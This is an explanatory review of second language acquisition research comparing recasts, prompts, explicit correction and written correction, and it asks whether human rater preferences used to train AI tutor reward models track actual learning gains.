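# Do human raters prefer the corrective feedback that helps people learn a second language?

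## What is being compared when raters' preferences are set against evidence of learning?

Corrective feedback is any response that tells a language learner, openly or by implication, that something they said or wrote is wrong. Researchers in second language acquisition have run classroom experiments on it since at least the 1980s. AI tutors now give corrective feedback too, and developers often train the language models behind them on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The way a tutor treats a mistake therefore depends partly on what the judges liked. Testing whether people prefer the corrections that teach best means comparing a preference with a learning gain, and researchers measure these in different ways.

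### Five responses to one error

Suppose a learner of English says "Yesterday I go to the cinema." A teacher who wants to react could say any of the following.

| Response | The teacher's words | Supplies "went"? | How openly it signals an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | "Oh, you went to the cinema." | Yes | Faintly, unless the teacher stresses "went" |
| Explicit correction | "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'." | Yes | Plainly |
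| Clarification request | "Pardon?" | No | Faintly |
| Elicitation | "Yesterday I…?" | No | Fairly plainly |
| Metalinguistic clue | "You need the past tense." | No | Plainly |

The definitions come largely from *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997), which analysed 18.3 hours of lessons in four French immersion classes near Montreal, where primary school children learn ordinary subjects through French. A recast repeats all or part of the learner's utterance with the error corrected, usually without mentioning the error. Explicit correction supplies the right form and makes clear that the learner's version was wrong. In elicitation, the teacher pauses for the learner to finish the sentence or asks directly for the form. Metalinguistic feedback comments on the rule or the type of error. A clarification request leaves the learner to work out whether the problem was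 grammar or background noise. Lyster and Ranta also counted a sixth type, in which the teacher repeats the error itself, often in a questioning tone ("I go?").

Lyster and Saito (2010), in *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA*, sorted these moves by whether the teacher supplies the right form or withholds it. Moves that withhold the form and push the learner to find it are called prompts (unrelated to the text people type into a language model). How openly a move corrects the learner is a matter of degree and much harder to classify. A one-word recast with heavy stress on the verb, for example, can be as open as an explicit correction.

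What the learner has to do depends on whether the feedback supplies the correct form or withholds it. A recast contains the correct form, "went", but a learner who mistakes it for agreement may not notice the error. A prompt withholds the answer, so it works only for a learner who already has some knowledge of the form, as Mifka-Profozic, Behney and colleagues point out in *Effects of Form-Focused Practice and Feedback* (2023).

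Studies label the same feedback differently, which can mislead anyone combining their results. In *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar* (2006), Ellis, Loewen and Erlam compared recasts with remarks such as "you need past tense", which they called explicit feedback. Lyster and Saito classified the same remarks as prompts because the teacher never gave the correct form. The same experiment can therefore count as evidence for explicit feedback in one review and for prompts in another.

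Written correction has a simpler version of the same division. Correction is direct when the teacher writes "went" above "go" and indirect when the teacher only underlines "go".

### How researchers measure learning

The experiment by Ellis and colleagues illustrates the usual design. They worked with 34 adults in three lower-intermediate classes at a private language school in New Zealand, and targeted the regular past tense ending "-ed". All the learners took a pre-test. Two of the classes then did two half-hour storytelling tasks on consecutive days. The instructor answered past tense errors with recasts in one class and with metalinguistic comments in the other. The third class, the comparison group, continued its normal lessons. Everyone took an immediate post-test the day after the second task and a delayed post-test 12 days later. The timing of post-tests varies a little between studies.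 Lyster and Saito, who pooled 15 classroom studies with 827 learners, counted tests within one week as immediate and tests after two to six weeks as delayed.

The choice of test matters at least as much as when it is given. Before any treatment, the New Zealand learners got 75% of the past tense items right on an untimed written test, where they only had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They scored 30% on an oral test, where they heard a statement such as "An American invent Microsoft Word", indicated whether they agreed with it, and then had to repeat it in correct English. They knew the rule but mostly failed to apply it at speed. Across the studies that Lyster and Saito pooled, the advantage of corrected learners over uncorrected ones was about twice as large on tests of free production as on grammaticality judgements.

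To compare results across different tests, researchers convert them into an effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two group averages, and SD is the combined standard deviation within the groups. On the delayed oral test in the New Zealand experiment, the class that had heard metalinguistic comments averaged 69.4% and the comparison class averaged 33.3%. The combined standard deviation is about 17.8 points, so d is 36.1 / 17.8, or roughly 2.0.

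That figure is too high, though, because the metalinguistic class was already ahead on the pre-test, by 38.9% to 25.3%. It then gained 30.5 points while the comparison class gained 8.0, a difference of 22.5 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations. Ellis and colleagues adjusted statistically for the head start and still found a reliable advantage over the comparison class on the delayed test, though they had found none on the immediate test. All of these numbers are rough because each class had only ten or twelve learners.

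A d of 1.3 is large by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's benchmarks. He suggested 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but only as a general guide. Plonsky and Oswald (2014), in *How Big Is "Big"?*, collected effects from 346 studies and 91 meta-analyses of second language learning. They found that effects were generally larger than Cohen's benchmarks would suggest, and proposed a separate scale for the field. An effect that is "large" by Cohen's standard may be fairly ordinary in second language research.

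Studies of correction need a comparison group because learners also improve through other lessons and by getting used to the test. In Lyster and Saito's pool, learners who received correction improved by 0.91 standard deviations between pre-test and post-test, while learners in the control groups, who by design received none, improved by 0.39. Only the remaining 0.52 might be due to correction. Mifka-Profozic and colleagues tested recasts and prompts on the English past tense with teenagers in Italy and Bosnia, and oral scores rose steadily in every group at both sites. The groups that received correction did no better than the group that received none, so without that comparison both treatments would have seemed to work.

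### Repair, revision and later use

Teachers often judge a correction by what the learner does next, which is the easiest outcome to observe. Lyster and Ranta counted how often the child who made the error, or a classmate, produced the correct form after each type of feedback. This happened after 46% of elicitations, 45% of metalinguistic comments, 36% of explicit corrections, 28% of clarification requests and 18% of recasts.

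These figures do not rank types of feedback by how much people learn from them. An elicitation calls for a reply in a way that a recast does not. When learners did not react to feedback of any type, the reason 75% of the time was that the teacher had carried on talking. Even a child who says "went" straight after the teacher has said it may only be repeating the word. Ellis and colleagues treat repair as a reasonable sign that the learner noticed the form, but say that it cannot measure learning.

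Revising a draft takes longer but raises the same problem, since the learner usually has the corrections in view. Truscott and Hsu (2008) reported that students who rewrote corrected drafts made fewer grammar errors in the rewritten text, but that the improvement did not carry over to a new piece of writing. Bruton (2009), in *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing*, questioned the design of that experiment, so it may not settle how much transfers. Either way, only a new task done without help can show what the writer has retained, because a better second draft may only reflect the corrections.

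Even unaided tests can favour different treatments depending on when they are given. In the experiment reported in *The Effectiveness of Revision Without Access to Corrections on Learning Development*, a hundred learners of English worked on the passive voice. Some received corrections and then revised their texts without access to those corrections, while others received corrections and did not revise. Those who had not revised were more accurate on the immediate post-test, but those who had revised retained their accuracy, so the immediate test alone would have favoured the wrong treatment for lasting accuracy.

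A learning gain here means improvement on a test the learner takes without help, measured against an earlier test or, better, a comparison group. Where possible, the test should come weeks after the correction.

### From preferences to a score

Preference data record which of two or more responses a rater judged better. A rater here is anyone whose judgement of feedback has been recorded. In *FEAT*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a preference dataset for English tutoring. The feedback addresses wrong answers to reading questions rather than grammar slips, but preference data for either can be built the same way. For each wrong answer, they gathered five candidate replies, one written by a person and four by language models. Human annotators ranked the five, and Seo and colleagues split each ranking into pairs (ten from a full ranking), labelling the higher reply "chosen" and the lower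 "rejected".

A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give any response a single number. Developers commonly use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same learner. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. The chance is 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The trained model's scores then guide the training of a second model, which talks to learners.

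Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The difference reflects how consistently raters choose one response, not how much better it is. If two corrections teach equally well but nine raters in ten pick the one that opens with "Nice try!", the fitted gap is about 2.2 points. If raters split evenly between two corrections, the fitted gap is zero, even when one of them would leave learners far more accurate a month later. The score r is thus an estimate of what raters of a certain kind tend to choose. It is in different units from d, and no formula converts one into the other, so any link between them has to come from data on learners.

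A reward model can also predict raters' preferences very well without showing whether the feedback helps people learn. The models that Seo and colleagues trained on the human rankings closely reproduced the annotators' order, scoring about 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and even completely different rankings of five items score about 0.4. This score measures agreement with annotators and doesn't take learners' progress into account.

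### Who judges, and what they answer

"Human preference" can mean the preference of annotators, teachers or learners, who know different things. A paid annotator typically reads a short exchange and never meets the learner. Teachers may read an equally short exchange, but they can draw on months of watching many learners. Learners know whether they understood the correction and how it felt to receive it, but not how they would have done with a different one.

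The wording of the task also matters, because raters asked which response is better apply their own standard, while raters asked whether a response meets certain criteria apply the standard of whoever wrote them. The annotators in *FEAT*, whom Seo and colleagues identify only as human, had to rank feedback by whether it was accurate and avoided giving the answer away. An annotator who liked plain answers still had to rank them lower. The rankings favour withholding the answer because the instructions did, so they cannot show that people like prompts. Nobody judged the replies in a second, cheaper dataset. Language models wrote some replies with quality criteria in their instructions and others without, and Seo and colleagues labelled the first kind "chosen", assuming they were better.

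Learners' answers to "Did it help you?" may be a poor measure of learning, even though the question sounds closest to it. Learners usually answer soon after the lesson, before any delayed test, and they may not judge their own progress well. After the final test, Ellis and colleagues asked learners which structures the oral test had been measuring, and only one could name the past tense. This is indirect evidence, since the learners weren't asked what they thought they had learned.

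Very few studies have collected preferences and test scores from the same people. Ellis and colleagues cite two experiments that did, and in both the learners preferred the more explicit feedback. In Nagata (1993), 32 university students learning Japanese received computer feedback with or without an explanation of the rule. Those who got explanations did better on particles, the small words that mark grammatical roles, but not on verb forms. Kim and Mathes (2001) compared explicit metalinguistic feedback with recasts for 20 Korean adults learning English and found no significant difference in gains. The preference therefore matched the learning results only for particles. Both experiments were small, and their group results cannot show whether the learners who preferred explanations were the ones who gained from them.

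Suppose raters compare two responses to the same learner error, and we know what kind of raters they are and what instruction they were given. The question is whether the response they choose more often also produces the larger gain on a test that learners take weeks later, without help.

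## Which kinds of spoken correction lead to learning?

Learners who receive spoken correction usually improve more than learners who receive none. Researchers disagree much more about which kind works best, and this question matters for raters because they choose between kinds. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Lyster and Saito combined much of the classroom evidence by averaging effect sizes across experiments.

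### The classroom averages

Lyster and Saito found 34 experiments that reported enough statistics to use. They excluded the 19 done in laboratories, where a researcher often works with one learner at a time, because they wanted to know what works in a classroom. The other 15 gave 43 comparisons between corrected and uncorrected learners. On average, the corrected learners scored 0.74 standard deviations higher at the end, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The averages for each type of correction, with their intervals, were as follows:

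| Type of correction | Lead over uncorrected learners (d) | Gain over the learners' own pre-test (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.74), 7 studies | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.86), 7 studies |
| Prompts | 0.83 (0.56 to 1.10), 7 studies | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.39), 6 studies |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 (0.57 to 1.11), 6 studies | 0.60 (0.23 to 0.97), 3 studies |

Truscott's *The Effectiveness of Error Correction* gives the cut-offs that Plonsky and Oswald proposed for effect sizes in second language research. A difference between groups counts as small from 0.40, medium from 0.70 and large from 1.00. The cut-offs for gains over a pre-test are higher, at 0.60, 1.00 and 1.40, because those gains include whatever the learners would have picked up anyway. Recasts have a small effect and prompts a medium effect on both measures, while explicit correction has a medium effect on one and a small effect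 on the other.

Lyster and Saito treated two averages as different only when their confidence intervals did not overlap. Only recasts and prompts met that test, and only for gains over the pre-test, where the interval for recasts ends at 0.86 and the interval for prompts begins at 0.89. When each is compared with uncorrected learners, the two intervals overlap. That overlap doesn't show that recasts and prompts are equally good, because intervals can overlap a little even when the averages differ. Calculated from the published intervals, the lead of prompts over recasts is between just below zero and about 0.64.

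Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every comparison as if it came from different people. Each study supplied about three comparisons on average, and two of the seven studies behind each average used the same 32 learners. But six studies compared recasts and prompts directly, on the same grammar and with the same tests, so the gap is unlikely to come from comparing different kinds of classes.

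The figures for explicit correction are harder to interpret. None of the six studies cleanly tests a bare correction such as "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'." In four of them, the teacher deliberately led learners into an error, wrote the wrong form on the board, crossed it out, wrote and said the right one, and added a short explanation. In a fifth, by Sheen, the teacher supplied the missing "the" and explained why English needs it there. In the sixth, DeKeyser asked a teacher to correct as often and as openly as possible for a whole school year, but the only example in the published account ("How many times?") looks more like a prompt. The 0.84 may therefore be due as much to the explanations or the use of the blackboard as to the correction itself. Only Sheen compared explicit correction with recasts in the same experiment.

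### Why other reviews give other averages

Meta-analyses of correction differ widely in their results. Truscott, a long-standing sceptic about correction, cites a survey of 18 of them whose overall effect sizes range from −0.155, a slight harm, to 1.16. Truscott attributes nearly all of this spread to which studies the reviewers included.

The 1.16 comes from Russell and Spada (2006), who pooled 15 studies, ten of them on spoken correction. They included experiments that measured only how well students revised a corrected draft, and Truscott rightly objects to this. Russell and Spada drew no conclusion about which type of correction works best, because they had too few studies of each.

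Mackey and Goo (2007) pooled 28 studies of conversation with learners, 20 of which involved spoken correction. Lyster and Saito report that Mackey and Goo's average effect in laboratories was 0.96 on immediate tests and 1.20 on delayed ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.76 in classrooms. Recasts alone averaged 0.96, nearly twice Lyster and Saito's own figure. Much of that difference is probably because three quarters of Mackey and Goo's correction studies took place in laboratories. A researcher can recast every error in one chosen form, while a teacher with a full class will miss many of them.

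The setting may change which types of correction work best, as well as how large their effects are. *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research* (Lyster and Ranta, 2013) points to several laboratory experiments that compared types of correction and found no difference between them. It argues that Loewen and Nabei's experiment, which Lyster and Saito had counted as a classroom study, belongs with these because a researcher worked with groups of four outside the lesson. An AI tutor also works with one learner at a time and can respond to every error in a chosen form, so the laboratory results may be the better guide to what it would achieve. This is an inference, because the feedback in these experiments usually came from a human.

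*The Effectiveness of Corrective Feedback in SLA* (Li, 2010) pooled 33 studies, including 11 unpublished dissertations. Corrective feedback had a medium overall effect, and the effect lasted. Published studies did not show larger effects than dissertations, which eases the concern that Lyster and Saito overestimated the effect by using only published work. Effects were larger in laboratories than in classrooms, and larger for shorter treatments than for longer ones. In Lyster and Saito's pool, by contrast, treatments of more than seven hours had an average effect size of 1.13, compared with 0.57 for those of one to three hours.

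Averaging over 33 studies, Li found that the effects of implicit feedback, such as recasts, lasted better than those of explicit feedback. This doesn't show that recasts teach more, because the finding is about how well an effect holds up between two tests, and a group can lose some of its lead and still finish ahead. In the New Zealand experiment by Ellis and colleagues, metalinguistic comments, which are explicit feedback, beat recasts on the delayed oral and grammaticality tests, though one small experiment can't overturn Li's average.

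Miller and Pan found a much smaller average effect, 0.25, across 71 comparisons from 22 articles in *The Effectiveness of Explicit Corrective Feedback in the Second Language Classroom*. Explicit feedback had almost no effect (0.01) in their laboratory studies, the reverse of the pattern found by Li and by Mackey and Goo. The studies they included largely explain these results. Sixteen of the comparisons come from a single computer experiment with an artificial language, and several other studies are about teaching grammar rather than reacting to errors. Miller and Pan's average is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a teacher tells a learner that "go" should be "went".

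Truscott's broader complaint is that positive averages depend on artificial tests. Filling in a verb ending doesn't show that someone can use the language. Lyster and Saito found larger effects on free production (0.97) than on judgements of grammaticality (0.45), which counts against this to some extent. Truscott could reply that only five studies used free production. Many such tests also steer learners towards the corrected form, and Truscott would accept only tests on which learners have no particular form in mind.

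### Why a recast or a prompt might work

The argument for recasts is based on timing. A learner who says "Yesterday I go to the cinema" and hears "Oh, you went to the cinema" gets the right form while still holding both the meaning and the wrong form in mind. Ellis and colleagues trace this argument to Michael Long and Catherine Doughty, who hold that the learner can compare the two versions without leaving the conversation, and so pick up the pattern without studying it as a rule.

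For the comparison to happen, the learner has to notice that something changed. Yilmaz (2016), in *The Linguistic Environment, Interaction and Negative Feedback*, reviews experiments in which researchers asked learners what they had been thinking when they received feedback, sometimes while replaying a recording. Learners took about 60 to 65% of recasts as corrections. In a study by Mackey, Gass and McDonough, learners of English correctly identified what was being corrected for 83% of feedback on vocabulary but only 13% of feedback on grammar. Later experiments found rates of 42 to 48% for grammar. Yilmaz warns that people also forget or can't describe what they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

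A recast may work even when the learner doesn't take it as a correction. Leeman (2003), whose experiment Ellis and colleagues summarise, taught adjective agreement to 74 university students of Spanish. One group heard recasts. A second group heard that there was a problem but not the right form. A third received no feedback but heard the correct forms with extra emphasis. Only the groups that heard recasts or emphasised forms outscored the control group, and they did equally well. If that holds generally, recasts help because they supply a clear example at a good moment, and telling learners they are wrong adds little.

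Leeman's result casts doubt on prompts, because they also withhold the right form. Lyster and Ranta defend prompts by drawing on skill acquisition theory. It holds that people often know a rule before they can apply it quickly, and that they get faster by repeatedly retrieving it while trying to say something. A prompt such as "Yesterday I…?" makes the learner retrieve the form, whereas a recast supplies it. The New Zealand learners are the kind of people this theory describes.

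Long objected that the main purpose of correction is to teach new forms, more than to speed up learners' use of forms they already know. Lyster answered that lessons can't consist only of new material. Both positions seem reasonable, because Long is thinking of learners who haven't met a form yet, and Lyster of learners who can't yet use it fluently.

The argument for explicit correction and comments on the rule is that they make learners more likely to realise they are being corrected and to find the error. According to Susanne Carroll's theory, as Ellis and colleagues describe it, feedback helps only if learners can do both. Carroll (2001) gave 100 adults different kinds of feedback while they formed nouns from English verbs, such as "helping" from "help". Every kind of feedback helped with the corrected words. Only the learners who had received an explanation of the rule or an indirect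 prompt could extend the pattern to other words, and those who had heard recasts could not.

Havranek and Cesnik (2003) studied ordinary lessons. They followed 207 university students of English through about 1,700 corrections and then tested the students on the corrected items. Getting students to correct themselves worked best, rejecting the error and then recasting it came second, and a recast alone came last. Skill acquisition theory predicts the same order. But the teachers chose how to correct each error, and a teacher is more likely to ask for self-correction when the student looks able to manage it. Some of the advantage of self-correction may therefore reflect what those students already knew.

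### The dispute over recasts

In 2013 the journal *Studies in Second Language Acquisition* published both sides of an argument about these comparisons. Goo and Mackey argued that the evidence for recasts was broad, that the experiments favouring other types were badly designed, and that researchers should stop comparing recasts with prompts because the two are too different to compare. Lyster and Ranta replied that teachers have to choose between them all day. Neither side was neutral, since Mackey and Goo had written the 2007 meta-analysis and Lyster had run several of the classroom experiments they criticised.

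In the main classroom experiments, one group heard recasts while the other heard a mixture of prompts (elicitations, clarification requests, repetitions of the error and metalinguistic clues). The most important objection is that any advantage for the second group may come from the variety of its feedback. Lyster and Ranta answer that the prompt groups received more kinds of feedback but no more feedback overall, that recasts also vary in length and emphasis, and that it would be odd for a teacher to use one prompt over and over. But they agree that variety may be part of why prompts are effective.

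That concession limits what we can conclude about raters. An annotator who prefers "Oh, you went to the cinema" to "Yesterday I…?" has rejected a single elicitation, but none of the experiments behind the 0.83 figure tested elicitation by itself. Takashima and Ellis, for example, used only clarification requests, and teachers who did use elicitation combined it with other kinds of prompt. Every experiment also measured the effect of repeated feedback rather than a single reply.

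Goo and Mackey also argued that prompts have an unfair advantage because learners get to say the sentence again, while a recast seldom calls for a reply. They wanted experimenters to control this, for instance by stopping all learners from replying. Lyster and Ranta objected that prompts are meant to get learners to reply. They also had some evidence from a laboratory study, in which Lyster and Izquierdo (2009) let learners try again after prompts but not after recasts, and the two groups gained equally. The extra speaking practice brought no visible benefit, which answers the charge of unfairness but also weakens the case for prompts, since retrieval and practice were supposed to be their advantage.

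Goo and Mackey also wanted experiments on forms that the learners had never met, without any grammar teaching alongside. Lyster and Ranta thought this close to impossible, because learners with no knowledge of a form would hardly attempt it in conversation, so the teacher would have nothing to correct. The teaching alone can't explain the differences between groups in the three main classroom experiments, because every group had the same lessons, including the one that received no correction. Lyster and Ranta are convincing on both points, but the classroom results apply only to forms the learners had already been taught.

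They also found faults in the studies that supposedly support recasts. In a well-known experiment by Doughty and Varela, the teacher first repeated the learner's error with extra stress and gave a recast only if the learner failed to correct the error. The experiment was therefore at least partly a test of prompting. In a later experiment by Goo, learners who heard recasts did no better than those who heard a grammar rule after each error. Both groups did better than the control group, but the control group hadn't done the exercises, so the exercises alone might account for the gain.

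Lyster and Ranta say that research had shown some benefits of prompts over recasts, but smaller ones than they had predicted. They advise against generalising about the benefits of any one type of correction and recommend that teachers use several.

### What changes the ranking

The type of error matters. In an experiment by Yang and Lyster, which Lyster and Ranta summarise, Chinese university students gained more from prompts than from recasts on regular past tense forms, but the two worked equally well on irregular forms. One plausible reason is that "went" sounds nothing like "go", so a learner can hear what a recast has changed, while the ending of "walked" is easy to miss. If so, a rater comparing a recast with a prompt would have two equally good answers to "Yesterday I go to the cinema", but the prompt would be the better answer to "Yesterday I walk home".

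Schenck (2022) focused on the grammatical feature being corrected in *How Selection of a Target Feature Impacts Corrective Feedback*, a meta-analysis that pooled 13 studies of spoken and written correction for Chinese learners of English. The size of the effect depended heavily on the feature. Recasts worked better than implicit prompts, such as clarification requests, when the structure was complex and had no close equivalent in Chinese. This fits the idea that learners can't retrieve a form they haven't yet learned. *Form-Focused Instruction, Technology, and Limitations* draws together similar syntheses for Korean, Persian and Chinese speakers, where the results also varied with the grammar, the learner's level and the first language.

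However, the thirteen studies cover so many features that there are very few studies of each. Only three compared recasts and prompts directly, and the effect sizes Schenck lists for them differ widely.

| Experiment | Grammar | Recasts (d) | Prompts (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Lyster (2010) | Regular and irregular past | 0.86 | 1.24 |
| Guo and Yang (2018) | "-s" in "she walks" | 0.11 | 0.35 |
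| Li and Iwashita (2019) | Questions and past tense | 0.08 | −0.01 |

Lyster and Saito's 2010 averages already include Yang and Lyster's experiment. In the two newer experiments, prompts did modestly better in one and tied in the other, and the effects were small in both. In the 2023 experiment by Mifka-Profozic and colleagues, neither recasts nor prompts beat practice without correction, so it doesn't support the ranking either. Three experiments are too few to overturn the 2010 averages, but they suggest that the lead of prompts is less dependable than it looks from those averages.

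The same list shows that the grammatical feature can't be the only influence on the size of the effect. Another experiment, by Zhao, used recasts on the same "-s" ending and found an effect of 0.92, eight times as large as Guo and Yang's. Zhao tested learners by having them repeat sentences aloud, while Guo and Yang had theirs write freely for fifteen minutes. Two studies aren't enough to tell whether the test or something in the lessons caused the difference, but it is far larger than the usual gap between recasts and prompts.

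Which type of correction works best may depend on the type of test. Lyster's 2004 experiment with ten- and eleven-year-olds in French immersion used four tests, each given twice. According to Ellis and colleagues, the children who received prompts beat the control group on all eight results, and those who received recasts did so on five. Lyster and Ranta say that recasts matched prompts on the oral tests and fell behind only on the written ones, but Ellis and colleagues record no significant difference between the prompt and recast groups. Lyster and Saito had too few studies to check whether the best type of correction depends on the test.

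Prior knowledge has a less obvious effect. Ammar and Spada (2006) taught "his" and "her" to French-speaking children of about eleven. Children with low pre-test scores learned more from prompts than from recasts, while those with high scores did equally well with either. Even if prompts depend on what learners already know, the weaker children had something to retrieve, because all the children had lessons on the rule. A low pre-test score also doesn't mean that a child had never met the form. The weaker children may also have been the most likely to miss the point of a recast.

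Age is the least certain of these influences. Across the studies Lyster and Saito reviewed, younger learners benefited more from correction, with a correlation of −0.51 between age and effect. A further analysis linked age to the effect of prompts but not of recasts, though they mention it only in a note because the numbers were so small. Prompts might therefore be better than recasts for children but no better for adults. However, the evidence on children comes from just two experiments, Lyster's and Ammar and Spada's, which gave them 9 and 7.5 hours of treatment, while adults in comparable studies had about 90 minutes. Lyster and Saito lean towards age as the explanation, but they can't separate its effect from that of the longer treatment.

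### What raters can be judged against

The best-supported claim is that correcting errors in a form the lesson targets helps more than ignoring them. Reviewers who chose their studies in very different ways have found this, and in the studies Lyster and Saito pooled, the effect was at least as large on delayed tests (0.84) as on immediate ones (0.63). If raters prefer a reply that ignores "Yesterday I go" in a lesson on the past tense, the evidence is strong enough to say that learners would, on average, learn less from the reply the raters prefer. The evidence is much weaker for correcting stray errors in free conversation. In all but one of the studies Lyster and Saito pooled, teachers corrected forms that the activities were designed to bring up repeatedly, and correcting every error may not work as well.

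A preference for recasts over prompts is harder to fault. It would go against the evidence if raters held it across many exchanges, the learners had been taught the form and still got it wrong, and the prompts were varied. Even then, the expected loss in learning is modest, perhaps 0.3 of a standard deviation, and that estimate comes from classes with a human teacher. For a single pair of replies, or a learner meeting the form for the first time, there is no research basis for calling the recast the worse choice. It would be more useful to check whether raters change their choice when they learn what the student already knows. Raters who choose the recast every time are ignoring that knowledge, which probably matters, even if no one can say which of their individual choices were wrong.

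We can't yet tell whether raters who favour explicit correction are right. On average, it helps learners as much as prompts do when each is compared with no correction, but the studies of explicit correction combined it with explanation and rarely compared it with other kinds of feedback.

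## Which kinds of written correction lead to learning?

Researchers have debated for decades whether written correction works at all, whereas with spoken correction they mostly disagree about which kind works best. Truscott (1996), in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, urged teachers to stop correcting grammar in students' writing, arguing that this doesn't make students more accurate and does some harm. Mohebbi (2021), in *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*, counted 2,480 citations of the article. The experiments that other researchers ran in reply are now the best guide to which of two corrections of a text will teach the writer more.

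### Truscott's case and Ferris's reply

Truscott relied mainly on four classroom experiments that each compared ways of responding to students' writing during a language course. Semke, Kepner and Sheppard each ran one, and Robb, Ross and Shortreed ran the other together.

| Experiment | What the groups received | Accuracy of later writing |
|---|---|---|
| Semke (1984), German, 10 weeks | Comments on content, corrections, both, or marked errors to correct themselves | No significant difference |
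| Robb, Ross and Shortreed (1986), English, 9 months | Corrections, error codes, highlighting, or a count of errors in each line | No significant difference |
| Kepner (1991), Spanish, 12 weeks | Corrections with brief explanations, or comments on content | No significant difference |
| Sheppard (1992), English | Error codes and talks about errors, or comments and talks about content | Verb forms equal, sentence boundaries better after comments on content |

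Some results even suggested that correction does harm. In Semke's study, students who received only comments on content wrote more fluently than the others and did better at filling gaps in a text. In Sheppard's study, the corrected students used fewer subordinate clauses by the end of the course. Sheppard suspected that they were avoiding sentences they might get wrong, though the two groups did not differ significantly in their use of subordinate clauses.

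Truscott also had a theoretical reason to expect correction to fail. Learners seem to acquire grammatical structures in a fairly fixed order, so a correction may be wasted on someone who isn't ready for the structure, and teachers can't reliably tell which structures a learner is ready for.

The experiments are weaker evidence than Truscott took them to be. A difference too small to reach statistical significance may still be real, and Kepner counted every error, which can hide an improvement in one or two forms. Robb and colleagues had no uncorrected group. Truscott treated the students who received only an error count as uncorrected, which is reasonable, since a number in the margin can't have taught them much. But all four groups also rewrote their compositions, and that may have helped everyone.

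According to *A Research Synthesis of Unfocused Feedback Studies in the L2 Writing Classroom* (Reynolds and Kao, 2022), Dana Ferris, a specialist in second language writing, replied in 1999 that Truscott's conclusion was premature because the studies differed too much to compare. Truscott answered that getting the same result under different conditions makes it more convincing. He would be right if each study were sound, but agreement adds little when the studies share a weakness. Ferris also distinguished "treatable" errors, which break a rule that students can look up, from errors that no rule covers. *Effects of Written Feedback and Revision on Learners' Accuracy* (Shintani, Ellis and Suzuki, 2014) summarises an experiment by Bitchener, Young and Cameron (2005) that gives this distinction some support. Students improved on the past tense and "the" but not on prepositions, which are largely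 a matter of idiom.

By 2004, Ferris had conceded that research had not yet proved that correction works, and was writing about how future studies might test this.

### Better drafts and better writers

Truscott objected that studies that seemed to show correction working had not tested whether it helps students learn. Fathman and Whalley (1990) found that students revised a composition better with a teacher's comments than without them. To Truscott, this showed only that help with a composition improves that composition. Lalande (1982) looked beyond the corrected draft, but the comparison group also received corrections, so the experiment compared two ways of correcting.

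Few early studies properly compared corrected and uncorrected students on new writing. Van Beuningen, de Jong and Kuiken (2008), in *The effect of direct and indirect corrective feedback*, wrote that researchers had shown only short-term benefits and that studies of long-term effects had flawed methods.

The same three researchers then tried to do better, in *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (2012). They worked with 268 pupils in the second year of Dutch secondary schools. Most came from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese families and had lived in the Netherlands from a young age. After a short biology lesson, every pupil wrote a text on the topic. A week later the researchers divided each class at random into four groups:

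- The first group received direct corrections of all their errors and revised the text.
- The second group received codes marking all their errors and revised the text.
- The third group revised the text without any feedback.
- The fourth group wrote a new text instead.

All the pupils wrote new texts one week and four weeks after this session. Both times, the two corrected groups were more accurate than the two uncorrected ones. The fourth group was included to test Truscott's suggestion that teachers should spend the time on extra writing practice, and practice was less effective than correction. The corrected pupils did not write simpler sentences or use a narrower vocabulary, so there was no sign of the avoidance that Sheppard had suspected.

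This experiment is good evidence that correction can improve later writing, though perhaps not for everyone. Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019) point out in their summary of it, *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy*, that these pupils heard and read Dutch all day, and that someone learning a foreign language in weekly lessons might respond differently.

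Later results have not all agreed. In *The comparative effect of direct written corrective feedback and metalinguistic explanation*, Shintani and Ellis (2013) reviewed the recent experiments on direct correction and found only one, by Truscott and Hsu, in which it failed to improve new writing. Direct correction also failed to improve new writing in their own experiment.

Shintani and Ellis also suggest that Truscott and Ferris were partly addressing different questions. Truscott was interested in implicit knowledge, which people use without thinking. Writers have time to think, so they can also use explicit knowledge, the rules they have consciously learned. Correction might therefore make someone's writing more accurate, as Ferris hoped, without changing how that person speaks. That would still be a worthwhile result for a tutor meant to improve writing.

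### Writing in the answer, marking the error or explaining the rule

Researchers label written correction inconsistently too. Van Beuningen and colleagues counted error codes, such as "T" for tense, as indirect correction because the student still has to supply the right form. Shintani and Ellis count them as metalinguistic feedback because they tell the student the type of error.

In the Dutch experiment, only direct correction made the grammar of new texts more accurate. Codes helped most with other errors, such as word choice. One likely reason for the grammar result, suggested by Chandler, is that direct correction gives the answer at once, while a student who sees only a code has to guess and can't check the guess. For example, a student who knows that "I go" is wrong might change it to "I gone". Bitchener and Knoch (2010) found that direct and indirect correction worked equally well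 at first, but only direct correction had a lasting effect.

Other comparisons, including those by Semke, Robb and colleagues, and Vyatkina (2010), found no difference. In *Direct and indirect metalinguistic feedback*, two classes wrote four essays and received either direct corrections or indirect metalinguistic feedback. Both used English articles about equally well overall. Reynolds and Kao describe an experiment by Mujtaba and colleagues in which direct and indirect correction were both effective, and how well the feedback worked was unrelated to how much students believed in it.

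Shintani and colleagues give more weight to the Dutch experiment because several of the other studies had no control group and the studies differed in almost every other respect. That seems methodologically right to me, but one strong experiment is a narrow basis for preferring direct correction.

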